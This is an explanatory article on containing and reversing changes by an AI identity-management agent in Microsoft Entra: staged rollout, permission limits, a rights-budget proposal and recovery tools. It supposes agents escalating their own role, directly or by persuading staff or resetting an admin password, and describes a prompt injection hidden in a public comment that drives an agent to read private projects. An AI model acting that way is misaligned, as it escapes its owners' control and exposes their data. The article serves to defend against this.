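Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes how the company's sign-in agent can help an administrator introduce a new rule in five phases. The rule must already be in report-only mode and apply to all users, and the organization needs at least five groups. The agent ranks these groups by likely impact, based on their size, how often earlier rules blocked their members, how much they sign in and which security controls they already use. The rollout starts with small, low-risk groups and ends with large, high-risk ones.

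An administrator reviews the plan, changes the groups if necessary and starts the rollout. The agent then copies the rule and turns on the copy for the first phase only. The original stays in report-only mode for everyone, so it keeps recording what the rule would block. Each time the administrator moves to the next phase, the live copy applies to another batch of groups. The administrator can also go back a phase, or skip the remaining phases and apply the rule to all groups at once. In December 2025, the agent could advance the phases automatically on a schedule, but Microsoft had dropped this option from the manual by June 2026.

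The rollout stops if the new rule blocks more than 10% of sign-ins during any phase. One passage in the manual describes this as a pause, but according to another, the live copy returns to report-only mode. A pause might leave the rule in force for the people it is already blocking, while report-only mode would let them back in. A company should therefore test what the stop does before relying on it.

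Changing what the rule requires also cancels the rollout, so an administrator cannot test a mild rule on the first groups and then enforce a stricter one on the rest.

### What a 10% limit can miss

Suppose a phase includes 2,000 sign-ins, 60 of them from the payroll team. If the rule blocks only those 60, the blocked share is 3%. The rollout continues even though nobody in payroll can sign in, because the rule can block up to 200 sign-ins in a phase of this size without triggering the stop.

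The limit may become less sensitive in later phases. If the agent counts sign-ins from every group already under the rule, 10,000 successful sign-ins from earlier groups could hide 1,000 blocked ones from a new group. The blocked share would be about 9.1% (1,000 / 11,000), even though the rule had locked out the entire new group.

A staged rollout can also miss problems with programs that run rarely. The quarterly payroll account might not sign in at all during a phase, so it would add nothing to the blocked share. Because the agent tends to start with groups that earlier rules seldom blocked, some problems will appear only in later phases, and success in the first phase is weak evidence that the last one will go well.

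A separate limit for each group would catch the payroll lockout but could also cause false alarms. For example, if a group has only ten sign-ins in a phase, two blocked sign-ins are enough to exceed a 10% limit. If 2% of sign-ins fail for unrelated reasons, about 1.6% of such groups would exceed the limit by chance. With 100 such groups, the chance that at least one stops the rollout is about 80% per phase. The company could avoid most of these stops by also requiring at least, say, five blocked sign-ins. It could also check the report-only results for each group before the first phase, which might reveal the 60 payroll sign-ins before anyone loses access.

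### Excess access produces no failed sign-ins

Phased rollout works for lockouts because a blocked sign-in leaves a record. It can miss excess access, since an account with too many permissions still signs in successfully. If an agent had given the 40 contractors access to the wiki in five batches of eight, the first eight would have opened the wiki normally and could also have read the production secrets. With no failed sign-ins to signal a problem, the agent would have continued with the other four batches.

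Microsoft offers phased rollout only for sign-in rules, so a company that wants to stage group edits has to decide for itself what should stop the rollout. After the first batch, it could check whether those eight people's effective access matches the request. It could also set an alarm that goes off if any contractor's account opens a production secret.

Microsoft's Drift Detection reports could also help because, according to Gerke, they show where people's permissions differ from those they are supposed to have. If the company waited a day between batches and the daily report revealed the problem, eight contractors would get access to the secrets instead of 40. But this works only if the company has recorded what access contractors should have. Access reviews are another way to find surplus access. Petri's *Microsoft Entra Tightens Identity Governance As AI and Shadow IT Risks Grow* reports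 that Microsoft now offers reviews organized by user, which may make an odd combination of rights easier to see.

### Limits on the agent's own powers

Staged rollout limits the damage from a single change. Limits on the agent's powers apply to all its changes, including unexpected ones, but they work only if the agent can't remove them.

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
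| A ceiling on the rights the agent can grant | The agent makes someone an administrator | Someone gains the same power through nested groups, if the ceiling covers only direct grants |
| No right to edit its own role | The agent gives itself more power | The agent persuades an employee to do it |
| No right to edit or delete logs | The agent erases the record needed to undo a change | The harmful change itself |
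| A cap on changes per hour | Thousands of bad edits before anyone reacts | One bad edit with a long reach |
| An end date on access that the agent grants | Surplus access lasts for years | Someone misuses the access before it ends, or a program loses access it still needs |
| No right to edit emergency accounts or their exemptions | The agent locks out everyone who could repair the damage | The agent locks out other employees |

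With a cap of 20 edits an hour, someone who notices a problem after three hours has at most 60 edits to examine. But a single edit gave the contractors 160 new account-resource pairs. A second cap, on the number of accounts that gain or lose access, would limit the damage better.

The ban on an agent editing its own role also has to cover indirect routes. For instance, an agent that can reset an administrator's password could sign in as the administrator and change the role. According to Microsoft, its sign-in agent ran in 2025 as the user who had enabled it, so the agent's power depended on who that user was. Agents that customers turned on after 17 November 2025 do not use that user's identity.

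Backups need the same protection as logs. Microsoft backs up Entra automatically every day and states that no user or application, even one with the highest privileges, can turn off, change or delete these backups. An agent that damages the directory therefore can't also destroy the copies needed to repair it.

### Tight limits and unfinished work

An agent with very few rights can do little damage, but it may also fail to finish its tasks or ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. Broad rights avoid those interruptions but give the agent power it doesn't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes letting agents borrow extra rights for short periods at a price. It cites a test in which six of 11 language-model agents chose a more powerful tool than the task required in over 30% of cases.

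In this design, an agent starts with a small set of permanent rights. It can borrow others from a larger set chosen by its owner, but it can never hold certain rights or combinations of rights. Borrowed rights expire automatically, and while the agent holds them, they use up a budget that refills over time. Before choosing a step, the agent sees how much of the budget each option would use. A separate program issues and withdraws the rights, so the limits hold even if the agent ignores this information.

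Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is:

cost per minute = s × (sum of the weights of the borrowed rights)

In the suggested scale, a right to read has weight 1, a right to write 3 and a right to administer 9. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, an agent may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. If the agent has one of the three, s is 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5. If it has two, s is 3, and the program always refuses the third.

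Suppose a coding agent has to repair a public software project. It has already read public comments, which count as untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Permission to change the public code also gives the agent a way to send information out, which raises the multiplier s from 1.5 to 3. Reading and writing together then use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute, or about 14 with the surcharge.

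An agent that reads for six minutes and then holds both rights for another six minutes uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. If it borrowed both rights for 20 minutes from the start, it would use 20 × 12 = 240 units and hold the right to write more than three times as long.

In another example, an attacker hides instructions in a public comment, and the agent starts borrowing access to its user's private projects. The budget runs out after the agent has had access to eight of them for 11 to 18 minutes each. The ceiling, not the budget, stops the agent from publishing what it read. It still applies after the borrowed access ends, because the agent may still have the private data in its memory.

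These figures come from a short simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the design, and Parkinson and colleagues warn against treating them as empirical results. They have not measured whether real agents respond to the prices or how many tasks those agents would finish. A budget that is too small makes the agent useless, while one that is too large provides little protection. An attacker could also use up the budget to stop legitimate work. The proposed first experiment would compare agents shown no prices, agents instructed to prefer fewer rights, agents shown prices, and agents shown prices with an enforced budget.

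The design fits an access agent less well than a coding agent. Changing access rights is in the heaviest class, and the paper's simulated ceiling forbids administrative changes entirely. An access agent could not work under that ceiling, so its owner would have to specify which groups and roles it may edit. In the example, a right can be lent for at most 60 minutes divided by its weight, which is less than seven minutes for an administrative right. In that time the agent could put the contractors' group inside the wiki group, and the edit would remain after the agent's right expired. Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding rights whose misuse cannot be undone, or requiring approval for every use.

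### Why restoring the old setting is not a full undo

Removing the contractors' group from the wiki group doesn't undo the disclosure of the production secrets, and contractors who are already signed in may keep their old rights for a while. Parkinson and colleagues add that requests already in progress will still finish.

Entra gives each account and group a permanent identifier, which other settings use to refer to it. Cayosoft, which sells recovery software, explains that a group re-created after permanent deletion gets a new identifier, even if its name is the same. Rules and role assignments still refer to the old identifier. If an agent permanently deleted the "Break Glass" group and an administrator created a replacement, the new group would not be exempt from sign-in rules. The next strict rule could then lock out the emergency accounts.

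The company also has to reverse the change in every system that copied it. Restoring an employee's account in the directory may not restore the role she had in the payroll application, particularly if that application deleted her record instead of disabling it.

### What Microsoft Entra can restore

Entra's two main recovery tools are a recycle bin for deleted items and daily backups. Microsoft's *Recoverability best practices* lists users, Microsoft 365 groups, cloud security groups and applications as restorable for 30 days after deletion. It describes all other types as immediately and permanently deleted, but this seems out of date, because Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Introduces Restore Capability for Conditional Access Policies* (2025) shows that customers can also recover deleted sign-in rules.

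Microsoft's *MC1183299*, a notice to administrators, explains that deleting a cloud security group immediately removes the access it gave. Restoring the group brings back its members, owners and settings. According to Cayosoft, the group also keeps the same identifier, so rules that refer to the group work again.

Thirty days would have been enough to restore the quarterly payroll group, because the job failed the day after the agent deleted the group, but it would be too short for a yearly job. An agent that deletes groups after 90 days without use would delete that job's group about 275 days before the next run, and the group would leave the recycle bin about eight months before anyone noticed.

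An agent could also empty the recycle bin early. Microsoft advises customers to check that their automation doesn't permanently delete groups straight after the first deletion, and lets them add sign-in requirements for permanent deletion.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026) reports that an administrator can deactivate an application instead of deleting it. A deactivated application can't sign users in or get new tokens, but it keeps its settings and permissions. A company could leave an apparently unused application deactivated for a year before deleting it.

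The daily backups cover changes as well as deletions. Petri's *Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery Helps Organizations Restore Critical Identity Data* reports that Microsoft now keeps them for seven days instead of five. Microsoft's *RM567885* (2026), a roadmap entry from September, lists a version with 30-day retention planned for December. Even 30 days is short for surplus access, which can go unnoticed for years.

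The tool has other documented limits:

- It can't recover permanently deleted items or items managed in a company's own on-premises directory.
- It doesn't cover mailboxes, files in OneDrive and SharePoint, or resources on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.
- It doesn't reverse changes to a group's owners or to the rules that add members automatically.
- It runs one job at a time, and a recovery of 500,000 changes can take up to 30 hours.

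It is less certain that the tool can restore group memberships. Microsoft cites changed memberships as one reason to use it, but its April 2026 list of recoverable group properties doesn't include members. The list also omits administrator role assignments in the directory. A company should therefore use a dummy group and account to test whether the tool restores both before relying on it to reverse an agent's changes.

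Restoring everything to an earlier date can do harm. Microsoft states that a recovery deletes accounts and groups added after the backup, although they go to the recycle bin. If a company makes 240 access changes a day and restores a backup from three days ago, it could reverse about 720 changes to correct one, and new employees could lose their accounts. Administrators can restore a single item instead, and Microsoft advises them to compare the backup with the current state first.

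Office 365 IT Pros' *Low-Key Debut for Entra ID Backup and Recovery* (2026) reports that the preview worked in every test the writer ran, but its history showed only how many items a recovery had affected, not which ones. *Recover Objects* (2026) adds that Microsoft's separate audit logs record all recovery actions.

### A safe order for reversing a change

A reversal is also an access change, and doing the steps in the wrong order can leave the harm in place. For the contractor edit, the company could proceed as follows:

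1. Stop the agent, and pause any syncing service that might spread the change or make it again.
2. Confirm that an emergency administrator account can sign in, in case the reversal causes a lockout.
3. Save the logs and current settings, and list every system that received a copy of the change.
4. Predict who would gain or lose access if the company reversed the edit.
5. Remove the contractors' group from the wiki group, then correct any copies in other systems.
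6. End the contractors' open sessions.
7. Replace the three production secrets and search the logs for anyone who used the old ones.
8. Give the contractors direct access to the wiki, and test that they can open it but can't read the new secrets.
9. Restart the agent with a limit that prevents the same edit.

If the company ended the sessions before removing the access, the contractors could sign in again with the same rights. If it replaced the secrets too early, they could read the new ones. The prediction in step 4 is worth waiting a few minutes for, but if it would take hours, the company should remove the access first and accept that some people may temporarily lose access they need.

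For the payroll lockout, the company would also stop the agent first, since it might otherwise delete the group again. An administrator would then restore the group from the recycle bin and confirm that the service account can read salaries. Before the administrator reruns the failed job, the payroll team should check whether any payments went out, so that nobody is paid twice.

A company can practice undoing a change before it needs to. Microsoft suggests creating a test group with access to a system that isn't in live use, deleting the group, and confirming that the access stops. An administrator then restores the group and checks that the access returns. Repeating the exercise with an application that receives copied accounts would show whether the roles in that application come back too.
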